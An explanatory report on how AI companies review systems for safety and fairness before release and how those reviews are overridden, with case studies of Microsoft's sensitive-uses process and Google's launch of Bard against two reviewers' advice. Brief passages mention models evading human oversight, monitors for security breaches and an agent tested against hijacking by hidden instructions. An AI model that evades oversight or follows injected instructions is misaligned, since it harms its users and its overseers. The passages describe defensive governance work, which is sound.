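# Institutional review of safety and fairness in AI development: review boards, safety frameworks and how they are overridden

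## How review before release works and how it is overridden

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) usually check a new system for safety and fairness before releasing it to the public. A safety review covers the harm a system could do through accidents, misuse, or behaviour its developers did not intend. A fairness review covers whether the system treats groups of people differently in ways that harm them, as a hiring tool would if it ranked women below equally qualified men. Reviewers go by many names, so "review body" here means any person, team, committee or board that a company asks to judge the safety or fairness of an AI system before the company makes a decision about that system.

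Reviewers are nearly always asked whether a system may go on to the next stage. How much their answer counts depends on whether the review body has a decision right, the formal power to approve, delay or stop a project. Many bodies can only recommend, and a body whose conclusions the company may decline to follow is an advisory board, whatever it is called. A company can also set conditions in advance and make them a release gate, a point in development that a system may not pass until it meets them.

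### What a review can change at each stage

A large AI model goes through roughly seven stages. Companies repeat some of them, and staff often start using a model while testers are still working on it.

| Stage | What happens | What a review can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The company decides what to build, for whom and from what data | The purpose, the data, whether to start at all |
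| Pre-training | The model acquires general abilities from a very large body of text, code or images | Whether the run continues, and the security around it |
| Post-training | Further training shapes behaviour, such as which requests the model refuses | What the training rewards, and how fast it proceeds |
| Evaluation | Testers measure abilities and look for failures | The depth of testing, and the safeguards the model needs |
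| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff use the model | Who has access, which tools the model can use, how closely people watch it |
| Limited release | Selected customers or a capped number of users get access | Filters, usage limits, whether to widen access |
| General release | Anyone can use it | Features and filters; withdrawal, if the company still hosts the model |

Objections are easiest to act on at the planning stage, when a reviewer who thinks a product should not exist has a fair chance of stopping it. That chance is poor once the company has paid for the training and given customers a release date. By then, the main decision still open is which safeguards to use, such as trained refusals, monitoring, access limits and security.

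OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), though, describes a pause in training itself. The company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, after a security incident and early evidence that its coming Astra model might have crossed the company's highest threshold for cyberattack skills. It kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones produced more evidence about the model's behaviour. Its monitors now flag likely breaches of critical security boundaries. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The case is good evidence that a developer can halt a run, but weaker evidence that a reviewer can make a developer halt one, because OpenAI acted after an incident and does not credit the pause to any review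 body.

Internal deployment is the stage that reviews most easily miss. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They point out that the most advanced systems exist there first, possibly with fewer safeguards than the versions customers later get, and that staff can use them to help build the next generation of models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that public scrutiny, which sometimes pushes companies to fix a released product, does not reach this stage, although decisions made here determine which products exist later and when. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reports that there is no standard way to report on internally deployed models.

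A review held only before public release comes too late to cover earlier use inside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's written policy on severe risks, also covers significant agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) used only by staff, if they represent a substantial advance in capability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties, covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades human oversight.

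A developer that still finds the risk unacceptable at the release stage can add safeguards, halt the launch, or recall a model already on the market. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also lists intermediate options such as gradual release and restricted public access. Microsoft released its search chatbot, Bing Chat, in this way. Microsoft (2023) told the UK government that experts had attacked the system in numerous rounds of testing before a limited preview, and that the company kept adding measurements as the preview revealed new problems. Its safeguards included a cap on the number of exchanges in one session, to keep long conversations from drifting. Reviewers who could never have stopped the product could still shape it, and much of the influence of review in practice is probably of this kind.

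### Five kinds of review body

An external advisory board consists of outsiders, and the company usually picks its first members. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) covers the choices a company faces in setting one up. Outsiders are freer to put the public interest first, but they take longer to learn what goes on inside the company and they meet rarely. Google planned four meetings a year for an eight-member council, which it shut down a week after announcing it. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but the company can still refuse to comply and face a claim for breach of contract. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board with binding powers, and these covered content on Facebook and Instagram rather than the release of AI systems. Other boards have to rely on publishing their views or resigning.

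An internal ethics or responsible-AI team has the opposite strengths. Management appoints it, but it sees far more, including design documents, test results and the product itself months before launch. Microsoft described several such layers, including a team of in-house attackers independent of the product groups and a Responsible AI Council under its president and its chief technology officer. The council can settle disputes because executives with authority over products sit on it, while a team without such executives has to persuade them. Management can also disband an internal team when it likes, and Schuett and colleagues note that its members have less protection if they argue for something unwelcome.

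Some developers have tried to make the outcome depend less on persuasion by writing a safety framework, a policy that links a model's dangerous capabilities to required protections and names who decides. It relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stricter requirements. One example is the ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided. At OpenAI, the review body is the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group receives one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, then recommends deployment, more testing or stronger protection. The final decision on whether a model meets the strict written requirements rests with the chief executive, who also runs the business that would sell it, or with someone the chief executive designates. OpenAI states that leadership can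 also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

The board of directors sits above management, and a committee of directors can review safety decisions on its behalf. When OpenAI (2024) set up its Safety and Security Committee, the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its four members, and the committee made recommendations to the full board. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced a committee independent of management, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, and did not name Altman among its members. The company's framework allows the board to reverse a deployment decision. However, management briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so the committee's understanding of a model depends heavily on the people whose decision it is checking.

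An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a model or examines the developer's risk assessment. Examples include METR, a research nonprofit, and the British government's AI Security Institute. Evaluators bring skills and credibility that a company may lack, but they have no decision rights, and the developer ordinarily decides whether to call them in, what access they get and for how long. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek such input. Anthropic has given up a little of this control. Since April 2026, the trust that elects most of its directors can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026).

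### The comparison with research ethics boards

Universities use a stronger kind of review. Before researchers in the United States run a federally supported study on people, an institutional review board (the American name for a research ethics board) generally has to approve it. The US Department of Health and Human Services sets out the requirements in its *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A board needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are outside science and one with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study may not help review it, except to supply information. The board can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and it can withdraw approval later if the study causes unexpected serious harm. University officials may reject a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve a study without the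 board's approval. The Food and Drug Administration's parallel rule, published in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), includes the same power to refuse a study.

The veto is strong because it rests on a rule the university cannot change. Its strength does not come from the board's independence, since universities commonly appoint their own boards and nearly all the members can be employees.

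This model of review would need some changes to suit AI. A research ethics board weighs the risks to the people in a study, and HHS instructs it not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Reviewers of AI would mainly have to consider those effects, because the harm usually comes from what people do with a model, or what the model does, after release. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI company's ethics board could play the same role but cover safety and ethics in general. The company would have to grant the board its veto voluntarily, and could take it back unless a contract or a law prevented it.

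### Five kinds of override

An override is a decision to proceed against a review's advice, to bypass the review, to proceed before the review is done, or to change the rule that would have stopped the project. The term does not imply that either side was right. Reviewers can be too cautious, and a company breaks no rule by declining an advisory board's advice. A company can override a review in five ways.

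- Overruling a recommendation: the review body advises delay, changes or refusal, and the person with the decision right goes ahead anyway.
- Bypassing the review: the company never asks the body, or asks only after it has made or announced the decision.
- Cutting its time: the review takes place, but the launch date leaves the reviewers days for work that needs weeks. US research rules limit this risk by reserving their quick procedure mainly for studies of minimal risk and for minor changes to approved ones.
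- Narrowing what it covers: reviewers examine the model but not the product built on it, or one type of harm but not another, or the company classes a large change as a small update that needs no review. Who settles the scope matters a great deal here. At OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a doubtful case falls under the framework.
- Rewriting the rule: the company changes the threshold, the required safeguard or the procedure, so that a project which would have failed the old rule passes the new one.

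Rewriting a policy is the hardest to judge, since a policy on a fast-moving technology has to change. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed and poorer tests. The reason is sensible, but the company also doubled a limit it had missed. To tell a repair from an override, one has to know what project was waiting at the time and whether the new rule let through something that the old one would have held up.

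The five also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. A reviewer who was overruled may later speak publicly about their objection, but after a bypass, a rushed test or a narrowed remit, there may have been no objection at all. The public's main source is often the system card, a report that the developer itself writes and publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

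### Why a company might release on evidence that favours delay

An override need not come from carelessness or bad faith. Simple arithmetic can produce one, as an invented example shows.

A company is ready to launch a model, but its reviewers ask for six more weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. The delay would cost $20 million a week, or $120 million in total. The reviewers estimate that the extra work would lower the chance of a $5 billion harm by four percentage points, which would reduce the expected harm by $200 million.

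If the company would have to pay for all of the harm, it delays, because delaying costs it $120 million and saves it $200 million. If it would pay for only half, with users, bystanders or taxpayers bearing the rest, delaying still costs it $120 million but saves it only $100 million, so it releases, even though the evidence and the reviewers' advice are the same. The decision changes when the company's share of the harm falls below 60 per cent.

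A company has more reason to press its reviewers when others bear part of the harm. On the same figures, a company that bears all of the harm would wait up to ten weeks for this reduction in risk, while one that bears half would wait no more than five. Managers at the second company may accept the review in principle but ask the reviewers to finish a week or two early. Or they may ask for better proof that the review reduces risk, because the extra work has to lower the risk by 4.8 points to be worthwhile for them, compared with 2.4 points for a company that bears all of the harm.

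The example leaves out several factors. Reputation can push a company back towards caution. If the harm would also cost the half-liable company $500 million in lost business, delay and release would be equally good for it financially. Safeguards take money as well as time, and OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power that the monitored models use when they run. Earlier release also benefits users in ways that don't appear in the company's accounts, and some harms, especially deaths, are hard to include in a calculation like this.

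Customers who switch to a competitor during the six-week delay may never return, which makes the delay cost more than $20 million a week. If the competitor's product is just as dangerous, the harm may also happen anyway, so waiting reduces the risk by less than four points. OpenAI's framework allows for this second possibility. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly, the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

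The largest omission is uncertainty about the probabilities. Real reviewers can seldom defend a figure like four points. They might say the reduction is between one and seven points, which puts the avoided harm between $50 million and $350 million. Either decision is then defensible, even for a company that would pay for all the harm. The $20 million a week, meanwhile, comes from a sales forecast, and few people in the meeting will dispute it.

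## Microsoft's review of face analysis and synthetic voice

Microsoft has reviewed high-risk uses of its AI since 2018, and has described several cases in which the review changed or stopped a product. Every AI system it builds falls under the Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook. Systems that could do serious harm also go through a sensitive-uses review, in which specialists examine each project. Microsoft rewrote the Standard between mid-2025 and mid-2026, but the three triggers for a sensitive-uses review are essentially the ones it published in 2023.

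### How a case moves through review

The second version of the Standard (Microsoft, 2022) requires the team behind a system to complete an impact assessment early, typically while defining the product. The team must get approval from designated reviewers before development starts. It must update the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

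While filling in the assessment, the team checks its system against two lists. Restricted uses carry specific limits set by the Office of Responsible AI, the central policy group that Microsoft created in 2019. Sensitive uses require a report to that office. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) gives the triggers, which apply to any foreseeable use or misuse that could:

- have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities
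- risk significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine someone's human rights

Misuse counts towards a referral, so a team can't avoid one by listing only harmless purposes. But the team answers the questions itself, so the process depends on the team recognising and reporting the risk. Microsoft tells teams in its guide to impact assessments to report "as early as possible".

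The office's Sensitive Uses team then sorts the cases and reviews each one with the project's staff and their Responsible AI Champion, an employee appointed to promote the Standard within a product or sales group. The reviewers read the impact assessment and product documents, and often consult other experts in the company. If a case is especially novel or could have a large impact, they take it to a Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members come from engineering, research, human rights, policy, law and customer-facing work. The panel advises, and the team issues the requirements the project must meet to go ahead. Some reviews have ended with Microsoft declining the project.

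Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, jointly lead the Responsible AI Council, which sits above the office. Microsoft told the UK government that the most advanced OpenAI models also went to a joint safety board of the two companies. A committee of Microsoft's directors oversees the whole programme.

The Standard is less strict about what happens when a system fails its tests. For example, a team that misses its own release criteria for human oversight must agree with its reviewers on a plan to manage the shortfall until it can fix it. The Office of Responsible AI has clearer authority over some sensitive uses with extra quality requirements, where it decides how to proceed if a system cannot meet the criteria.

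Microsoft's fairness rules draw on embarrassing results in speech recognition. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' systems on recorded interviews. Microsoft's performed best, but it still got about 27 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 15 per cent for white speakers. When it announced the new Standard, Microsoft (2022) admitted that its testing before release had not accounted well enough for the diversity of speech. It hired a sociolinguist and set out to collect more varied data.

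Under the Standard, a team building such a system would choose the largest gap it will accept between groups, say five percentage points. If tests showed a gap of 12 points, the team would have to reconsider the data and design, record any justifiable factors such as background noise, and tell customers about the gap that remained. The fairness requirements make it harder for a company to overlook a disparity, as had happened with speech, but they do not stop it from releasing a product with a disparity it knows about.

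### Face recognition for a California police force

Microsoft's best-known refusal came before the first version of the Standard, which dates from autumn 2019. A California law enforcement agency wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, so that officers could scan the face of anyone they pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects. Smith explained the decision at a Stanford conference in April 2019, according to *Microsoft Rejected Some Sales of Facial-Recognition Software*, a Reuters report published by VOA. Microsoft refused because it concluded that officers would hold innocent women and members of minorities for questioning disproportionately often, since the AI had been trained mainly on pictures of white men.

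Small differences in accuracy matter at that scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers scan 5,000 innocent white men and 5,000 innocent Black women, and the software falsely matches 0.1 per cent of the men and 0.5 per cent of the women. The police would have a false reason to question 5 of the men and 25 of the women.

Smith cited no error rates in that account. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, contains the best-known measurements of Microsoft's face software at the time. It tested how well commercial systems told women from men in photographs. Microsoft's system was wrong for 20.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. This supports the worry about training data, but we can't use it to estimate how many people the police would have wrongly questioned, because guessing someone's gender is a different task from matching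 a face to a list of suspects.

Microsoft (2021) later credited the refusal to its sensitive-uses process. It said it had also refused because face recognition was technically difficult in such an uncontrolled setting and because it had come to think the technology needed public debate and new laws. It dated the red line for this use to "as early as 2018".

Microsoft refused only certain uses of face recognition. It turned down a request to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that the nonprofit Freedom House rated not free, but it supplied an American prison, reasoning that the setting was limited and the technology would improve safety there. It had not ruled out sales to the police in general before June 2020, when Smith said the company would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights. Vanian (2020),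 in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*, noted that Amazon had announced a one-year pause the day before and that IBM had left the market earlier that week. Review explains the California decision well, but the timing of the general ban points at least as strongly to outside pressure.

### Limits on synthetic voice

Custom Neural Voice creates a synthetic voice that sounds nearly identical to a real person's. AT&T used it for a talking Bugs Bunny in a shop, and the insurer Progressive used it for its advertising character Flo. A fraudster could also use it to impersonate someone.

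Microsoft's sensitive-uses review led the company to restrict the product but keep selling it. Microsoft limited who could buy it, published a list of acceptable uses and a code of conduct, and added technical checks meant to ensure that the speaker takes an active part in creating the voice. Existing customers also had to apply, and would lose access if Microsoft had not approved them by 30 June 2023, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want AI recognizing your emotions anymore*.

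Fairness evidence played no visible part in this decision. The objection to synthetic voice was that it could deceive people, and the error rates Microsoft discussed in the same announcement came from speech-to-text software. The review led to what became the Limited Access policy, under which customers for certain sensitive services must say what they want to do, and Microsoft approves only uses that fit its predefined categories. Microsoft extended the policy to face recognition in June 2022 with *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, which required new customers to apply immediately and gave existing customers a year to get approval.

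### The withdrawal of emotion and gender inference

On the same day, Microsoft announced that its Azure Face service would stop guessing people's emotions, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost these features within days, and existing customers were to lose them later. Activists and academics had objected to such software for years, according to Jordan News' *Microsoft plans to eliminate face analysis tools in push for ‘responsible AI’* (2022).

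The objection to emotion inference was that it might not measure emotion. Experts inside and outside the company pointed out that scientists do not agree on what "emotions" are. Sarah Bird, a product manager in Microsoft's Azure AI unit, wrote in a company blog post quoted by Fortune (2022) that the link between facial expression and emotional state did not generalise across uses, regions and demographic groups. This is also a fairness problem, since employers had used such tools to monitor job applicants in interviews. An applicant whose expressions differ from those in the training data could get a worse score than another applicant who feels the same. Microsoft did not publish error rates by demographic group with the decision.

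Microsoft's measured accuracy at inferring gender had improved before it withdrew the feature. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test for a 2019 paper, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8 to about 1.5 per cent. The company had known about the benchmark by then, so performance elsewhere may have been worse. Still, the original gap is a poor explanation for a withdrawal three years later. A better explanation is the objection in Microsoft's guide to impact assessments that sorting everyone into male or female erases other gender identities, which more accurate software would still do.

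The Standard's "fit for purpose" goal gave reviewers stronger grounds for removing a feature here than its fairness rules would have. It requires a team to show that a system is a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. If the evidence does not support an intended use, the team must either stop advertising that use and warn customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system. A reviewer who doubts that faces reveal emotions can therefore ask for the whole feature to be removed, while one who finds unequal error rates will usually get a redesign and a disclosure.

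Microsoft ended public access to emotion inference but kept using it in Seeing AI, its app for blind people.

### What the case counts leave out

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 1,900 sensitive-uses cases since 2019, nearly a quarter of them from the latest twelve months. The monthly average has more than tripled compared with the company's earlier figures.

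| Period | Cases | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 to January 2021 | More than 200 | About 11 |
| July 2022 to May 2023 | Almost 150 | About 14 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 | About 38 |

More than 30 per cent of the latest cases involved AI agents, software that operates a computer, or other autonomous features in office products. Nearly 30 per cent were custom systems for particular customers. Of those, almost 21 per cent (roughly 28 cases) were in healthcare and life sciences and 10 per cent (roughly 14) were in financial services. These categories do not show how many cases raised a fairness problem or involved face analysis or synthetic voice. Microsoft also reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features under a separate procedure over the same year.

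The figures measure the reviewers' workload. Microsoft does not publish alongside them how many projects it refused, delayed or substantially changed, how many reached the expert panel, or how often executives overrode a reviewer's advice. The total would be 450 cases whether Microsoft had refused five or 90. Even a refusal count would need careful interpretation, because teams may drop ideas they expect to be refused before reporting them, or never report projects that they should.

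All the report's examples are products that went ahead. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, had a sensitive-uses review because it acts on a user's behalf. Its developers tested it against attempts to hijack it through hidden instructions, and made it ask for approval before sending or changing anything the user had not already authorised. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and made it generally available in June. The reviewers plausibly made the product safer, but readers cannot tell which of their requests, if any, went unmet.

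### The Ethics and Society team, and what successful reviews had in common

In March 2023 Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, which had helped product developers apply the company's AI principles. Casey Newton and Zoë Schiffer reported the closure in the newsletter *Platformer*. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft cut the remaining jobs during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The Office of Responsible AI, a separate group, stayed open.

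Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people responsible for this work in product teams and in the office over the previous six years. Later in 2023 it counted nearly 350 employees, more than a third of them full-time, so the work continued on a considerable scale. Former members of the closed team said that the office wrote principles that product teams often did not know how to apply, and that their own job had been to turn these into designs. The headcount does not show whether anyone took over that job. Former members also told *Platformer* that they had proposed protections for living artists before the test launch of an image generator, and that the company launched it without them. Microsoft said it had changed the tool in response to their concerns.

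*Platformer* also obtained a recording of the 2022 reorganisation meeting, in which John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told the team that Scott and the chief executive, Satya Nadella, were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Scott co-chairs the council at the top of the review system. Executive support probably helped in all the face and voice cases, and Smith defended the California refusal in public. But executives who want caution about one product can still want speed on another.

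A written rule seems to have mattered less than one might expect. There was none in the California case, which led to the red line. A rule was more useful in 2022, when the company was withdrawing features that customers already used and needed a reason that applied to all of them. Clear scope was more common across the cases. The reviewers judged one police deployment, one voice service and a short list of facial attributes, and in each case they could name the harm and a specific remedy. The Ethics and Society team had a much broader remit and, as far as the reporting shows, no power to hold a launch.

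These decisions probably cost Microsoft little revenue, although it has not published a figure. It gave up one contract in California, kept selling the voice service to approved customers, and kept the face service but removed its emotion and gender features. Generative AI was central to the company's strategy by early 2023, and Microsoft has not published a case in which a sensitive-uses review stopped a product that important.

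## Google's refused products and the launch of Bard

In 2020 and 2021, Google's review committees turned away customers and held back features, mostly over concerns about bias. Executives considered Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, vital. In March 2023, two reviewers recommended against releasing it, but the company released it that month.

### Review under the 2018 AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018. According to Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), the company promised not to develop AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, or deploy AI that causes overall harm. Jen Gennai, who helped write the principles, set up a Responsible Innovation team that year to apply them to products, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a company-wide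 panel of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers, could hold a product back.

Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to other businesses, had two committees of its own. Iced Tea examined general tools that many customers might use, and Lemonaid examined systems that a particular customer wanted Google to build (Kahn, 2022, *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*).

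Ethics review was compulsory for Google Cloud's customer deals and new products. Two employees said that ethics review of products elsewhere at Google was almost entirely voluntary, although it was required for research papers and for research in sensitive areas such as biometrics. Insurance Journal's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reported their account.

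Google also sought outside advice in March 2019, through the advisory council that it shut down about a week later. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. The council never reviewed a product, so its failure is evidence about how to choose members but provides little evidence about whether outside advice would have worked. Everyone who judged the products described below worked for Google.

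### Refusals over bias

In September 2020, a financial company asked Google Cloud for AI to help it decide whom to lend to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold, according to Claims Journal (2021), which republished a Reuters report. After weeks of internal discussion, Lemonaid, which had about 20 members, voted unanimously against the project.

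The committee objected that the system would have to learn from past data and might repeat past discrimination. In a hypothetical case, a bank approved 80 per cent of applicants from one district and 40 per cent from another, although both groups had the same incomes and debts. A model trained to predict those decisions would learn to rate applicants from the first district more highly, even if it was never given their race. If most people in the second district were Black, the model would repeat the past discrimination in new loan decisions.

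Lemonaid had already rejected three similar proposals within a year, and it now decided to decline every deal related to creditworthiness until research on countering bias had caught up. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who ran responsible AI at Google Cloud, and her counterpart in sales had both wanted a broader ruling. Even a salesperson might want one, since they probably lose less from a clear rule than from a refusal after weeks of talks with a customer.

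Google's reviewers raised a similar objection to emotion analysis. In 2020 the Advanced Technology Review Council held back new services for reading emotion, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. Iced Tea then blocked 13 emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, that Google had planned to add to a Cloud tool. The tool already sorted faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. Google had sold that version since 2015 and was still selling it in September 2021, while the committee considered dropping it. Google also declined to build a system that would judge support-centre callers' stress from their breathing and tone of voice, again because of possible racial or ethnic bias.

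Google's managers described these decisions to reporters, and they had every reason to pick flattering ones. Still, with the lending vote the company gave up a chance at new business it wanted, though it lost no existing business and no competitor's credit-scoring tool threatened its search engine.

Google also announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, three people with knowledge of the process told the New York Times for an April 2023 report, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*.

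### From "code red" to release

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. In December Google declared a "code red" over the threat to its $149 billion search business. A New York Times report, republished by Khaleej Times, attributes the declaration to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Fortune (2023), Pichai later said that he had not used the phrase himself, though he did not deny that someone had.

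The Advanced Technology Review Council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer and a member of the council, told its executives that Pichai was pushing hard to release the company's AI and that they should fast-track such projects. Gennai attended and described the meeting to her staff, and the Times reviewed a recording of her description. By her account, Walker called this "the company priority", asked for people's concerns and added "Let's get in line." Some executives said they would maintain safety standards.

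Gennai gave her team a similar message that month. Google scored products in several categories on their readiness for release, and child safety still required 100 per cent. For fairness, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch, instead of 99 per cent.

Bloomberg did not report how Google calculated the scores or what Bard scored, and an 80 per cent score does not mean that a product treats a fifth of its users unfairly. Gennai was also only making a suggestion at a meeting. Her remarks are good evidence that the head of the review team expected standards to fall, but weaker evidence about why Bard passed, because the known objections to Bard were mainly about false and dangerous statements.

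By January 2023 Google had changed its review procedure. An internal presentation described a fast track for reviews called the "Green Lane", a search for ways to let development teams review their own work, and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept. Accuracy and safety remained priorities for a planned demonstration of chatbot search, but for other services the company intended to curb problems such as hateful or dangerous output rather than prevent them. That month Google also cut at least three people from its responsible AI team, including the head of governance and programmes, as part of a much larger round of layoffs.

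Google announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented its AI-powered Bing. Bard then gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in a public demonstration, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value, according to Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?*. Later in February, an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

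Staff who tested the chatbot shortly before its release found more serious faults. One wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. Another reported answers about scuba diving that would probably cause serious injury or death.

In March two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. They recommended blocking the release because they believed the chatbot was not ready despite its safeguards. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the two reviewers. The Times' sources said she removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and called it an "experiment".

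### The evidence and Gennai's reply

Bloomberg interviewed 18 current and former Google workers and reviewed internal documents. The Times drew on 15 current and former employees of Google and Microsoft, along with documents and the recording. The two reports agree on the main events, but some people may have spoken to both, so the second only partly confirms the first. The recorded remarks and the staff messages are better supported than the account of the evaluation, which neither report reproduces. The Times cited two people for the edits to the document.

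Fox Business' *Former Google employee* adds one anonymous source, who said that experts had called the chatbot unsafe and that Gennai had edited their responses. The source also said that reviewers could ask product teams to run tests but could not force them to. Google replied that these were old claims from a single former employee and gave an inaccurate picture of how it launches AI. The account is consistent with the earlier reports but adds little independent support.

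Gennai disputed the newspapers' interpretation. She told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should go ahead, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not solely hers. She had sent the resulting analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

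Neither reply contradicts the report that two reviewers wanted to block Bard. If Gennai is right about their role, Google had narrowed the review so that its staff could list harms but not conclude that the product should wait. If the leaders above her made the decision, the main question is whether they knew about the recommendation. If they read it and disagreed, they knowingly overruled their advisers. If it had been removed from the document before they saw it, they would have had a list of risks, possibly a longer one, without learning that the people who wrote the evaluation thought the safeguards were inadequate. The published evidence does not settle which happened.

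### Whether competition weakened the review

The lending refusal is a poor comparison for Bard because Cloud had compulsory review and Lemonaid was judging one customer's request. Meena is a better comparison because it was a similar chatbot, and Google held it back when no rival had a popular equivalent. By 2023 the competition had changed, but so had the technology and what Google knew about its users.

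Evidence beyond the timing also supports competition as an explanation. Walker told the review council what the company's priority was, and the internal presentation set out a faster process and a greater willingness to take risks. Employees told Bloomberg that the company had instructed staff responsible for safety and ethics not to get in the way of generative AI tools. According to Fortune (2023), the US Justice Department argued at its antitrust trial against Google that a "code red" mandate had replaced the company's hesitation, although the department was trying to win a case. Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, denied at the same trial that the company had rushed Bard out because of Microsoft. She said Google had been hesitant because the technology was new and made mistakes.

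Google's earlier hesitation may have been partly commercial. Entrepreneur reported that in December 2022 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told employees the company had to act more conservatively than a small startup because of the "reputational risk". ChatGPT's popularity suggested that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes. If Google's hesitation was partly commercial, its reviewers had influence partly because executives feared embarrassment, and they lost that support when falling behind competitors became more embarrassing than releasing a chatbot that gave wrong answers.

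There is also a reasonable case for launching Bard. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, so Google could observe how people used a similar product, which it could not do when it held back Meena. Withholding Bard would also have prevented less harm if people who would have used it asked ChatGPT instead. A limited release also exposes faults that internal testers miss. Some Google employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

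Google's *3 emerging practices for responsible generative AI* describes what the company did before and during the release. Hundreds of employees volunteered to try to make Bard break its policies. The developers restricted its use of "I" statements after tests showed that it could seem like a person, and Google capped the number of exchanges and added a button for checking answers through search. An Associated Press reporter who had a long conversation with Bard that March found none of the disturbing behaviour that ChatGPT had shown, according to Fortune (2023). One conversation is limited evidence, however, and a chatbot that stays calm can still give diving advice that could kill someone.

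These measures make the release easier to defend than Google's treatment of the reviewers. Google could have kept their recommendation in the document, explained why it was overruling it, and launched to the same small group. It could also have said in advance which failures would stop it from expanding access. Google's account of the launch lists safeguards and ways to give feedback but no such conditions, and by July 2023 the company had expanded Bard to 40 languages.

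Competition therefore best explains the faster reviews and greater tolerance of risk. An earlier decline probably contributed, since more than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that the turning point was the departure of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021. This does not prove that releasing Bard to a limited group was the wrong decision.

### The rewritten principles

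Gennai's team carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, including Bard's, and she left her role in January 2024, according to a Wired report excerpted by OODA Loop. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reported that Google moved 90 per cent of the team into Trust and Safety, part of the global affairs division that Walker led. In April, Google moved other responsible AI teams from its research division to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Google said in *Building for our AI future* that it did this to bring them closer to where it builds its models.

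In February 2024, between those two changes, Google had to switch off a feature of the chatbot, by then renamed Gemini, that generated images of people. To make the product fairer, the developers had tuned it to show a range of people, but they had not allowed for requests where doing so was clearly wrong. Google promised to test the feature extensively before turning it back on. The feature could have scored well on a fairness test that did not include such requests.

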